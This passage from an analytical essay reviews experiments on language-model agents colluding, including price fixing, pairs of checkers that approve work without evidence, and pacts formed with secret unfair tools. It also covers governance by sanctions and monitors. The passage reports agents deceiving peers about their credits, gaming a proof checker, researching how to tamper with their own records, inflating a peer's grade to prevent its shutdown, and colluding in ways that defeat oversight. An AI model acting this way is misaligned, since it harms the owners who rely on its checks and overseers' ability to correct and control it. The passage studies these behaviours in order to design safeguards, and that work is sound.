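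Offences fell from 4.6 per cent of Grok agents' actions in the Grok town to 0.4 per cent in the mixed town, while the Gemini rate fell only from 5.3 to 4.2 per cent. Akkil and colleagues attribute the Grok decline to the restraining influence of better-behaved neighbours. A simpler explanation is that Grok agents provoked each other, and each had only two others to fight with in the mixed town instead of nine. An agent's model did not fully determine its behaviour, since one of the three Gemini agents in the mixed town committed only 3 offences.

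Crime in the mixed town eventually levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that residents may have begun to restrain themselves, but according to the company's first account, seven of the ten had died by then. Only three agents were left to commit crimes, so the plateau is poor evidence that they had learned to live together.

The Claude town was peaceful but not entirely honest. Its residents passed a tax on inactive members on the first day, and over the whole run they cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98 per cent of them in favour. The town also had the most confirmed deceptions of any. In 18 cases, an agent told a peer that it had no credits left and would shut down, although it still had some. One plea to five peers counts as five cases, so the number of separate incidents is much smaller. Some members therefore took from others under false pretences, which is closer to free-riding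 than to violence.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 also took part in Anthropic's migration experiment, where most of its runs ended by force or never settled. A stable disposition to keep the peace does not easily explain its behaviour in both settings. The town's residents had a town hall and knew from the start that others lived there, and one resident could usually succeed without undoing another's work. The coding agents had incompatible orders and no agreed procedure for resolving the conflict.

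Most comparisons between towns rest on one run each, though the company says repeated runs had the same general outcome. It also chose cheaper models, and its Grok agents used a version that does not reason before answering, so more capable models might behave differently.

The vote Barkley describes, to "kill" a peer, took place in a follow-up with seven towns that the company published in September 2026. The company exposed residents to phishing and misinformation, and in that scenario agents had accepted false information from their peers without checking it. A high voting threshold gives an accused agent little protection if most voters believe the same false claim.

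## Acting together against the one that will not go along

The residents of Emergence AI's mixed town voted out an aggressor. A group could also vote out a member just for refusing to join the others in breaking a rule.

### What a group needs

To act together against one member, agents need a common interest that the member threatens, a way to agree on a response, a way to identify who is not cooperating, and a penalty they can impose on that member alone.

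Suppose three sellers in a price cartel each pay 10 for a product, and customers buy from whoever is cheapest. If all three charge 15 and 24 customers buy, they share a profit of 120, or 40 each. A seller that charges 14.99 takes every customer and earns almost 120 in that round. If the others then cut their prices to 10 for good, nobody makes a profit again. If each seller values profit in the next round at δ times profit in the current one, keeping to the agreed price is worth 40/(1 − δ) to each of them, which is at least 120 when δ is 2/3 or more. With eight sellers, each earns only 15 a round, and δ has to be at least 7/8. For n sellers the threshold is 1 − 1/n, so a larger cartel is harder to hold together.

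The three sellers have a common interest, and they can see from posted prices who has undercut the others. But they have no way to punish only the price-cutter, because a price war also costs each loyal seller 40 a round. To do that, they need a power other than setting prices, such as the right to take down the price-cutter's listing.

Honest agents need the same four things to police a saboteur, and all four work just as well against a member that has done nothing wrong. A member that follows the rules may even be easier to identify than a saboteur, since it has no reason to hide its actions and one rejection among many approvals is easy to see. But it can appeal to the owner, so agents that turn on it must stop it from doing so or count on an owner who doesn't care. Honest enforcers would welcome a report to the owner.

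### Sellers that agreed on prices

Anthropic put between three and eight agents into a pricing game much like this one. All paid the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to divide the market. By the third round, the sellers had explicitly agreed on price floors.

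Anthropic then removed every direct channel, and the sellers matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but matching prices alone don't establish that, because sellers competing fiercely would also converge on a price close to what they paid. The price level would distinguish the two, but Anthropic doesn't give it.

Buyers were the victims in this game. Anthropic does not report any seller holding out for lower prices or being punished for it, so the experiment shows how easily sellers find a common interest and a way to agree, but not how they would treat a seller that refused. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes a slightly closer case. In one simulated auction, a seller running on Grok 4 drew up a rota, directed the other sellers' asking prices and told one of them to sit out when trading was unprofitable.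 This was discipline within a cartel, but the seller that sat out had not defied anyone. Another language model scored the games for illegality, and the share scoring at least 7 out of 10 ranged from 19 per cent for Grok 3 Beta to 75 per cent for Grok 4. These models date from 2025, and the scores depend on one model's judgement.

### Approving work without the evidence

Collusion can also begin among agents whose job is to check each other. Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) studied this in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*, which *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. Two agents worked side by side for ten episodes. In each episode, each agent completed its own task, such as testing code or extracting records, and then the two exchanged messages and accepted or rejected each other's work. Under the rules, an agent could accept its partner's work only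 after receiving the complete work log.

The agents could obey this rule only by rejecting every time. They had five rounds of messages with 200 characters each, or 1,000 characters in all, while the average log ran to 5,289 characters, according to the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita. But the pair earned 10 points for each correct verdict, and the work was usually right.

Let p be the probability that the partner's work is correct. Accepting the work without checking it earns 10p points on average, and rejecting it earns 10(1 − p). In Luo and colleagues' runs, p was about 0.87, so accepting earned about 8.7 points and rejecting about 1.3. The two agents shared the reward, so when one followed the rule and rejected the work, both earned about 7.4 fewer points per episode.

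Across ten models, both agents accepted without the log at least once in 93.6 per cent of sequences. Rzeczpospolita adds that this became the norm in 79 per cent, and that 66 per cent of all episodes ended this way. It also describes three routes by which pairs got there, and names a model that was prone to each:

| Route | What happened | Model and rate |
|---|---|---|
| Open agreement | The agents agreed in the chat that both would accept | Gemini 3.7 Flash, 90% |
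| Following a breach | One agent accepted and earned points, and its partner then relaxed its own standard | GPT-5.6 Luna, 62.5% |
| Silent convergence | Both decided separately to ignore the rule | Claude Opus 4.6, 68% |

Silent convergence is barely coordination, because two similar agents received the same feedback and drew the same lesson. It still left the owner with approvals they could not rely on. In Luo and colleagues' runs with Qwen3.6-27B, 10.5 per cent of all verdicts accepted faulty work, which is about one in seven acceptances.

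### What happened to the partner that kept the rule

In the first episode of Luo and colleagues' runs, every agent followed the rule and refused to accept work without the raw log. They later stopped following it, mostly because of the feedback. An agent that rejected correct work learned afterwards that its verdict had been wrong, and one soon wrote in its private notes, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing". Qwen agents gave in after two such corrections on average. More than half had done so by the third episode, and all had by the sixth.

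Luo and colleagues also trained a version of the model to hold out, rewarding it for verdicts based on evidence, and paired it with an untrained partner. The trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5 per cent of its verdicts. Its partner did so in 69.0 per cent, compared with 72.5 per cent when both agents were untrained, a difference that chance could easily explain. So the partner neither retaliated against the trained agent nor learned from its example.

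However, the rule-keeper's partner had few ways to retaliate. It could not suspend the rule-keeper, and it could take away the rule-keeper's points only by losing the same number itself. Otherwise it could only reject the rule-keeper's work, which the rule already required. We can therefore infer little from its restraint about what it would have done with real power over the rule-keeper.

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) put a rule-keeper into a pair that was already colluding. He let two agents play until both had accepted without evidence twice, then erased one agent's memory, which in effect replaced it with a newcomer. He ran this test on GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, using a shorter exchange of messages.

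When the reward stopped at the same moment, the newcomer never joined in. The old colluder still accepted in 73 per cent of its verdicts with GPT-6 Luna, 99 per cent with DeepSeek and 56 per cent with Gemini. Alongside its former partner, the GPT-6 Luna colluder had accepted 88 per cent of the time and the Gemini colluder 100 per cent, so a partner that keeps to the rules can make a colluder accept less often.

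Collusion returned when the reward continued. With GPT-6 Luna, the pair accepted together two more times within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. This seems to be because one agent was already accepting and only the other had to give in, rather than because the colluder influenced the newcomer. The colluder accepted in 75 per cent of its verdicts and the newcomer in 40 per cent. If they had decided independently, both would have accepted in 30 per cent of episodes, close to the actual 33 per cent. The newcomer's rate was only a little higher than the 31 per cent among agents in entirely new pairs, and Cahyono found no reliable difference. Gemini was the exception, with newcomers accepting 49 per cent of the time beside a colluder and 22 per cent in new pairs.

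### An offer to work against the others

In those pairs, breaking the rule harmed somebody outside the game. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) gave agents a chance to gain at the expense of other agents. They describe this as testing the move from "We could work together" to "We could secretly work together against them".

Four agents played one of two games, and one agent received an offer of a secret advantage, which it could refuse. If it accepted, it chose a partner, who could also refuse. The advantage was either a private channel for the two of them or a stream of strategic hints, and the offer openly described it as secret and unfair to the others. In Liar's Bar, players bluff about the cards they lay down, and the next player may challenge the bluff. In Cleanup, players gather apples that grow only if somebody keeps a river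 clean, and they can freeze a neighbour for five steps.

Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools, the channel and the hints, at least 98 per cent of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused, but their refusals depended on how the offer was worded. When it still gave exclusive access but did not mention unfairness, Qwen accepted the channel 58 per cent of the time and the hints 90 per cent, while Claude accepted the channel 100 per cent of the time and the hints 49 per cent. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, followed the same pattern.

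Claude's refusals of the openly unfair offer are also weaker evidence than they look that it objected to the unfairness, because it refused even a fair tool that every player could have. Qwen accepted the fair tools every time, so it distinguished between a fair and an unfair advantage. When the offer itself stated ethical concerns, acceptance fell to between 0 and 16 per cent among the larger models that had almost always accepted. A stated objection from one member might therefore stop a pact from forming, although here the objection was part of the offer and did not come from a peer.

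The instruction to win explains part of the result. Without it, GPT-4.1 accepted the hints 14 per cent of the time, down from 100 per cent, but still took the private channel every time.

To see what agents did with the tools, Zeng and Rudzicz tested only four small models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In Liar's Bar, agents with the channel challenged in 31 per cent of cases instead of 98, because they had agreed to let each other's bluffs pass. Their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points a game. In about three-quarters of their messages, they picked out a target among the other players. In Cleanup, the two players outside the pact almost stopped freezing others and cleaning, perhaps because they spent so much time frozen.

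The pair clearly coordinated against two particular agents, but these were rivals they had left out, not agents that had refused to join or insisted on a rule. The game was also competitive, so some players had to lose.

The agents that refused to go along were the invited partners. When GPT-4.1 accepted a hint offer, it chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 95 per cent of the time. Claude always declined, so only 3 per cent of GPT-4.1's accepted offers and 5 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's led to a working pact. Claude faced no consequences because the procedure ended there. The proposing agent could not approach another partner, punish the refusal or stop Claude from warning the victims, and Claude had no special means of warning them.

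### Who the target was

Taken together with earlier cases, these experiments differ in whom the agents acted against.

| Case | Who acted together | Who bore the harm | What happened to a member that held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pricing game | Three to eight sellers | Buyers | Anthropic reports no such seller |
| Shi, Zhang and Yang's pairs | Two agents that checked each other | Whoever relied on the checks | Feedback told it that it was wrong, and it usually gave in |
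| Zeng and Rudzicz's games | Two players of four | The other two players | The pact did not form |
| AI Village contest | Agents that voted to exclude a suspected saboteur | GPT-5, which was innocent | Nobody opposed the vote |
| Emergence AI's mixed town | Residents that voted to remove an aggressor | Mira, the aggressor | Mira voted for its own removal |

Of the five cases, only the AI Village contest and the mixed town show a group acting against a single member, and in both the voters believed that member had done wrong. The other three show agents colluding against outsiders, rivals or a rule. None of the five shows agents joining to punish a peer for keeping a rule they wanted to break. Recruiters on the message board in the Hugging Face incident did pressure reluctant members, but they used arguments and wanted help with risky experiments rather than silence.

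The designs explain much of this gap. A pair has no majority, and neither the sellers nor the checkers could penalize one agent alone. A researcher could test what agents would do with such a power by staging the earlier example of the lift inspectors. Four agents would have a reason to approve reports without reading them, a scripted fifth would refuse to sign, and any majority could remove a reviewer's rights. The researcher could score the result using the method in *Colosseum* (2026), an audit of teams that are supposed to cooperate. It measures whether some of the agents pursued a hidden goal of their own and how much this harmed the common one, so agents that only talk about a plot don't count as having carried it out.

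### Would many AI systems collude?

An older dispute concerns much more capable AI systems, which some researchers hope to keep in check by having them review one another. A common objection is that the systems would collude against the people in charge. Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that designers can readily prevent this, and repeated the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*.

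He says collusion is easier when the group is small, its members are alike, they talk freely, they interact repeatedly and can see what the others do, and a plot can succeed without everyone's cooperation. A designer can reverse each of these conditions by having many different systems propose answers, rewarding others for finding faults in those answers, limiting messages to narrow channels, and having each system handle one question without remembering the last. One honest critic can then be enough to stop a deception.

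Critics reply that if twenty systems much cleverer than their designers would all gain by cooperating, they will find a way, perhaps one the designers never imagined. Giving the systems different goals does not remove the gains, because only exactly opposed goals leave nothing to bargain over. Copies of one model may not need to bargain at all. Others think Drexler is right about large, carefully designed groups, but that two highly capable systems in an unrestricted exchange would almost certainly collude.

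Drexler claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so an example of agents colluding refutes him only if they were in an arrangement he recommends. Shi, Zhang and Yang used nearly the opposite of his design, pairing similar agents that dealt with each other repeatedly, had a full memory and shared a reward. Experiments like theirs can still test whether the conditions he names have the effects he expects.

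Adding agents to a group makes it more likely that at least one will refuse to collude, but only to the extent that the agents differ. If each agent would independently refuse with probability 0.1, a group of three has a 27 per cent chance of containing at least one that refuses, and a group of eight has a 57 per cent chance. If all eight are copies that decide alike, the chance stays at 10 per cent. Cahyono cites research by Keppo and colleagues in which adding sellers reduced collusion among language models, though not steadily. Anthropic's sellers, however, colluded in groups of up to eight. There is also an argument for smaller groups, since autocrats often keep their inner circles small so that a plotter will find fewer allies.

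**Diversity.** Cahyono replaced one colluder with a newcomer that ran on a different model, and collusion still returned within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs. In new pairs with the same mix of models, it formed in 38 of 90. Using models from different developers is clearly not enough to prevent collusion. The outcome depended on how readily the newcomer's model relaxed the rule. On the ten sequences that Luo and colleagues compared, pairs running on Gemma 4 31B colluded in 14 per cent of episodes and pairs running on Claude Opus 4.6 in 82 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 blocked pacts that other models proposed. Drexler's proposal, however, relies on giving agents opposing jobs, such as proposing answers and finding faults in them. None of these tests did that, and the partners in the checking game shared one reward.

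The evidence on memory is more favorable to Drexler. Collusion never appeared in the first episode of Luo and colleagues' runs, and erasing both agents' memories when the reward stopped ended it in all of Cahyono's pairs. When only part of the memory was deleted, such as the private notes or the chat, collusion continued in eight of nine combinations of model and deleted part. Memory matters less when the gain is obvious from the start. Zeng and Rudzicz's agents accepted an unfair advantage from a single offer, and Anthropic's sellers proposed a deal in the first round.

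Both sides of the dispute assume that agents follow their payoffs, but Cahyono's results make this doubtful. In one version, he took 10 points from an agent each time it accepted without the log. Accepting then earned 10p − 10 and rejecting earned 10(1 − p), so breaking the rule could never earn more, however good the partner's work was. Pairs still accepted without the log in 66 per cent of episodes with GPT-6 Luna, 100 per cent with DeepSeek and 98 per cent with Gemini. The agents saw only a lower score and had just four episodes to work out why. When agents received a message identifying the violation, the rate fell to 19 per cent with GPT-6 Luna but stayed above 80 per cent with the other two.

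According to Rzeczpospolita, when Shi, Zhang and Yang rewarded agents simply for accepting, Gemini 3.7 Flash's collusion rate fell from 72 per cent to zero. An agent that wanted only points would have accepted more. The newspaper's explanation is that the model broke the rule only when doing so could be justified as serving accurate judgement. This fits Cahyono's view that colluders have come to believe a summary is good enough evidence, a belief that changing the reward does not correct.

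None of these experiments rewarded an agent for exposing its partner, as Drexler's design would reward a critic. Cahyono mentions a theoretical result that a single participant can break up collusion between pricing algorithms if it plays a no-regret strategy, meaning one that does about as well over time as the best fixed choice would have. Customers reward a seller that stops colluding, but a code reviewer has no customers, so the owner would have to supply the reward.

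An honest agent has the most power when the others need its consent, but this also gives them the strongest reason to get rid of it. In the checking game, a joint approval needs both agents, and the trained rule-keeper cut joint approvals from 65 per cent of episodes to 8.5 per cent. The attack on Hugging Face continued although one agent stayed out, because it did not need every agent. The AI critics Drexler proposes would be in the position of agents whose consent is needed. A designer who relies on them should therefore make sure that the systems they criticize cannot remove them, cut their budgets or choose their successors.

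## Rules, records and sanctions that change the outcome

An agent that objects to a shared wrong is unlikely to stop it if its peers profit from the wrong and control the penalties. An outside enforcer could make the wrong unprofitable. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues tested this in *Institutional AI* (2026) with pairs of agents that could earn more by not competing.

### A market that two firms can divide

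In a Cournot market, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as their total output rises. In this study, two firms sold the same two products. Each agent ran one firm, saw up to 30 rounds of past prices, quantities and profits, and could not message its rival.

The market comes from an earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which two firms are tempted to stop competing because each earns more by making a single product. Each product sells for 100 − Q/2, where Q is the total amount of that product made. Firm 1 can make product A for 40 a unit and product B for 50, and firm 2 has the opposite costs. If they compete, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other. Both products then sell for about 63, and each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If each makes 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other, the price rises to 70 and each earns 1,800.

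A firm that breaks this arrangement by also selling 20 units of its more expensive product gains 200 in that round and costs its rival 600.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured how far each firm specialised and how far one firm dominated each product. They compared both figures with the competitive level and gave every run a tier from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). The complete division in the example falls in tier 4.

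The study compared three regimes. In the first, the firms had no rules about collusion. In the second, each firm's prompt prohibited coordinating output, dividing the market and restricting production, and warned that somebody might be monitoring. In the third, software enforced public rules with sanctions. The agents ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three same-model pairs and three mixed pairs. Each pair played 15 runs per regime, for a total of 90 runs per regime.

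| Measure | No governance | Written prohibition | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written prohibition made little difference overall. Pairs running on Grok-4 Fast colluded less when it was in place (an average tier of 2.40 instead of 3.20), but pairs running on GPT-5 Mini colluded more (3.60 instead of 2.93). Enforced rules lowered the average tier for all six pairs. Some agents in DeepMind's swarm had similarly stopped obeying a written warning once they decided it was a bluff.

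### How a firm moves from one status to another

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call their set of rules a governance graph. It lists the statuses a firm can have and the permitted moves between them. A program called the Oracle checks the market's public figures against fixed thresholds. A second program, the Controller, changes a firm's status using only the moves in the graph, and records each change in a log that allows additions but no edits. Each firm can see the other's status.

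In an invented example, a firm earns 1,800 a round by making only product A. The Oracle opens a case, and the Controller moves the firm from Active to Warning. This costs the firm nothing, and it receives a notice in its prompt that it can recover by making both products. If it still makes only product A, it moves to Fined and loses 35 per cent of its profit, or 630. That leaves 1,170, less than it would earn by competing. Further violations raise the rate to 75 and then 100 per cent. If the coordination lasts long enough, the Controller can move the firm to Suspended, which stops its production for a fixed period, such as five rounds.

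The firm also receives a credit after two clean rounds, which it can use to lower its fine by one level. It then moves briefly to a status called Credited before returning to Active.

In the 90 governed runs, the Controller issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and only 12 suspensions. It refused another 244 requests for a suspension because the coordination had not lasted long enough. The firms received nearly five fines per run, so they were responding to punishment as well as to the threat of it, and some responded poorly. By round 25 of one run, a GPT-5 Mini firm had paid $3,028 in penalties and faced the top rate, but still had not had a clean round.

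### What the enforcement can get wrong

In the study, a sanction deters collusion when pS ≥ Δπ, where p is the probability that the evidence triggers the sanction, S is the expected loss from it and Δπ is the gain from colluding. In the example, colluding adds 356 a round and the first fine is 630, so the Controller has to impose that fine in at least 56 per cent of collusive rounds to deter collusion.

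False accusations weaken every firm's reason to obey, so the Controller has to catch colluders more often to deter collusion. If it also fines competing firms in 20 per cent of rounds, competing earns only about 1,343 on average, and the Controller has to catch colluders 72 per cent of the time.

The Oracle could flag an innocent firm because it checks results, not agreements. If firm 2 stops making product A, firm 1 has the whole market for A without changing anything. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set the thresholds to keep false alarms rare, but they don't report a test with a firm scripted to compete honestly, so the actual false-alarm rate is unknown.

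The collusion tiers can also miss collusion. Suppose each firm makes 30 units of each product. Neither firm specialises or dominates, so the run scores 0, but both products sell for 70, as they do when the firms divide the market completely. Each firm earns 1,500, which is still more than it earns by competing. The Oracle also checks for firms whose quantities stay close together, so it might detect this, but the results in the table would not show it. Profits fell by 16 per cent under enforced rules, which suggests that the firms did not simply switch to this kind of collusion, though the fines account for part of the fall.

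It is also unclear how much the fines themselves contributed. Every round, each firm received a notice of where it stood and what to change, while the written prohibition never changed. One of Cahyono's models largely stopped approving work without evidence when a message named the violation, but not when its score merely fell. Notices without fines might therefore have some of the same effect, at least on some models.

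### Graduated sanctions and collective choice

The market's penalties follow graduated sanctions, a principle that the political scientist Elinor Ostrom drew from communities that share resources such as fisheries and pastures. Penalties are mild for a first or minor offence and rise with repetition and seriousness. An offender can return to good standing, and a mistaken accusation does limited harm at first. But repeated checks do not always correct a mistake, because a program that misreads an honest firm's position will probably misread it again in the next round and give the firm a harsher penalty.

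Ostrom's principle of collective choice is that those who live under the rules can help change them. Members often know best which rules suit their work, and they may be more willing to enforce rules they helped to make. The firms in the Cournot market had no say in the rules, which the researchers wrote.

According to The Next Web, Paglieri and his colleagues at DeepMind treat their swarm's library of proofs as a shared resource in Ostrom's sense. They propose that swarms govern themselves through graduated sanctions and collective-choice rules, using open channels that people can audit and monitor. In a passage quoted by The Indian Express, they argue that the real choice is between groups that form by accident in hidden channels and groups "designed with governance in mind".

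They reject the simpler remedy of repairing the checker, arguing that exploiters will look for a new flaw after each repair and are faster and more persistent than the people making the repairs. This is a fair point about checkers in general, but sanctions do not avoid the problem, since somebody still has to tell a false proof from a real one. A repair would also have been easy in this case. The checker blocked four commands, and blocking a fifth, which let agents redefine a theorem's symbols, would probably have stopped most of the cheating.

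DeepMind's swarm had no sanctions, so it did not test the proposal, but the result of a vote there would have depended on the voting rule. The 24 whistleblowers were too few for a majority of the whole swarm. Among the 38 agents that knew of the flaw, they had a simple majority but were two votes short of two-thirds. An early vote might have gone better for them, because five of the 14 cheats held back from cheating at first.

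Nearly all the regulars on the Hugging Face message board joined the attack, so a vote there would have approved it. They could also have made joining a rule and punished the few that stayed out. Collective choice is safer when the owner sets some rules that members cannot vote away, such as the ban on attacking outsiders, and lets them decide other matters, such as how to share a queue. Gupta's simulated fishing villages lasted longer when agents could vote on a common rule, which is modest evidence that letting members decide such matters helps.

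### Cutting off a peer's tools or computing power

A warning or a fine works only if the offender responds to it, but an agent without tools can do little even if it ignores both. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* points out that the software around a model determines which actions it can take, so an order to stop does little while the agent can still use its tools. Peers could also act faster than people, and no person was reading the complaints in DeepMind's swarm.

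A cut-off has to cover every route. Hugging Face locked out OpenAI's agents on 13 July, but according to ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents*, they turned to OpenAI's own systems and continued until 19 July, when OpenAI began shutting them down. Homeland Security News Wire recommends that organisations run "stand-down drills" on whole teams of agents, ordering them to stop and then checking that they have lost access and stopped all activity.

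Letting agents get a peer suspended gives them a reason to make false accusations. In DeepMind's swarm, an agent that got an honest rival suspended for ten minutes could have claimed the rival's problem, and the rival would not have regained it when its tools were restored. Accusers can also make honest mistakes, as they did about GPT-5 in the AI Village.

An impostor could also make accusations in a peer's name or cast the peer's vote. Some agents in the Hugging Face incident adopted digital signatures. A signature identifies the key that produced a message, but it doesn't show that the message is true or that each key belongs to a different agent. ITWeb reports that around one in five agents in the incident researched how to tamper with their own records. An agent's own account is therefore poor grounds for a sanction, and the group needs a log that its members cannot alter, like the one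 in the Cournot study.

A majority of agents can be wrong even when none of them is lying. If five agents each judge an accusation correctly 70 per cent of the time and decide independently, their majority is right about 84 per cent of the time, but only 70 per cent if four of them copy the first. Redwood Research suggests that training models to work as subagents, which take assignments from a coordinating agent, may make them more inclined to comply with peers and copy them. Adding more agents that copy each other to a vote would do little to improve its accuracy.

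The most serious danger is capture, in which colluding agents use their policing power against the member that obeys the rules. Choosing agents that each accept correction does not rule this out, since Anderson cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that such agents can still resist correction as a group. The four careless lift inspectors in the earlier example could have removed the fifth just as easily through a formal procedure with votes and signed messages.

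### Who should decide

| Who decides | Main advantage | Main danger | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peers | They know the work and can act at once | Rivalry, copied judgements and capture | Fines in games, and votes to exclude or remove an agent in two simulated settings |
| A program with fixed rules | It applies the same thresholds to every agent | It can mistake an innocent pattern for a violation | Warnings, fines and suspensions in the Cournot market |
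| A separate AI agent | It can weigh explanations and unfamiliar evidence | It may share the group's errors or collude with it | Vaid's reviewer, which could reject work but not suspend an agent |
| People | They have authority over the agents and answer for the result | They may act too late or never see the evidence | No comparison with the other three in these experiments |

The Cournot study is the best evidence that sanctions can change a group's conduct. It supports enforcement by an outside program but provides little evidence about giving peers the same powers, because neither firm could accuse or suspend the other. The researchers also caution that two firms in a simple market are a narrow test and that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds.

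A separate AI agent could handle cases that no threshold anticipates. Anderson advises running it on a different model from the agents it monitors, ideally one from a different family, because a situation that makes one copy of a model misbehave is likely to affect other copies. It also needs to see what the whole group is doing. In a cyber espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, hackers split their work into harmless-looking tasks for separate Claude agents, so a monitor that followed only one agent might have found nothing wrong.

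Anderson also warns against relying on an additional AI grader during training. If bad behaviour still earns a high reward, agents have an incentive to hide it better or to collude with the grader. Catching violations may not prevent more of them either. Vaid's reviewer rejected almost every cheat, but a third of the agents that later saw a rejected cheat still cheated.

Buie-Moltz (2026), in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of the US Congress introduced in July 2026. It would require developers of certain powerful AI systems to remain able to slow, suspend or shut them down, and would give federal officials emergency authority to intervene. The bill concerns developers and officials, and would not by itself settle when one AI agent may suspend another.

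Timothy Laseter, a professor of practice at the University of Virginia's business school, told Buie-Moltz that companies might hide failures if reporting them automatically led to punishment or a shutdown. Agents may react similarly, since some models in Potter's experiments inflated a peer's grade when a low grade would get the peer shut down. Pausing the accused agent while a person investigates would reduce this risk, but a separate program should preserve the evidence during the pause. The pause would also have to suspend deadlines for every agent, or an honest agent could still lose its work because of a false report.

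None of these studies tested that combination. A fair test would put both a cheat and an honest dissenter in the same group, because a system that quickly removes the cheat might remove the dissenter just as quickly.
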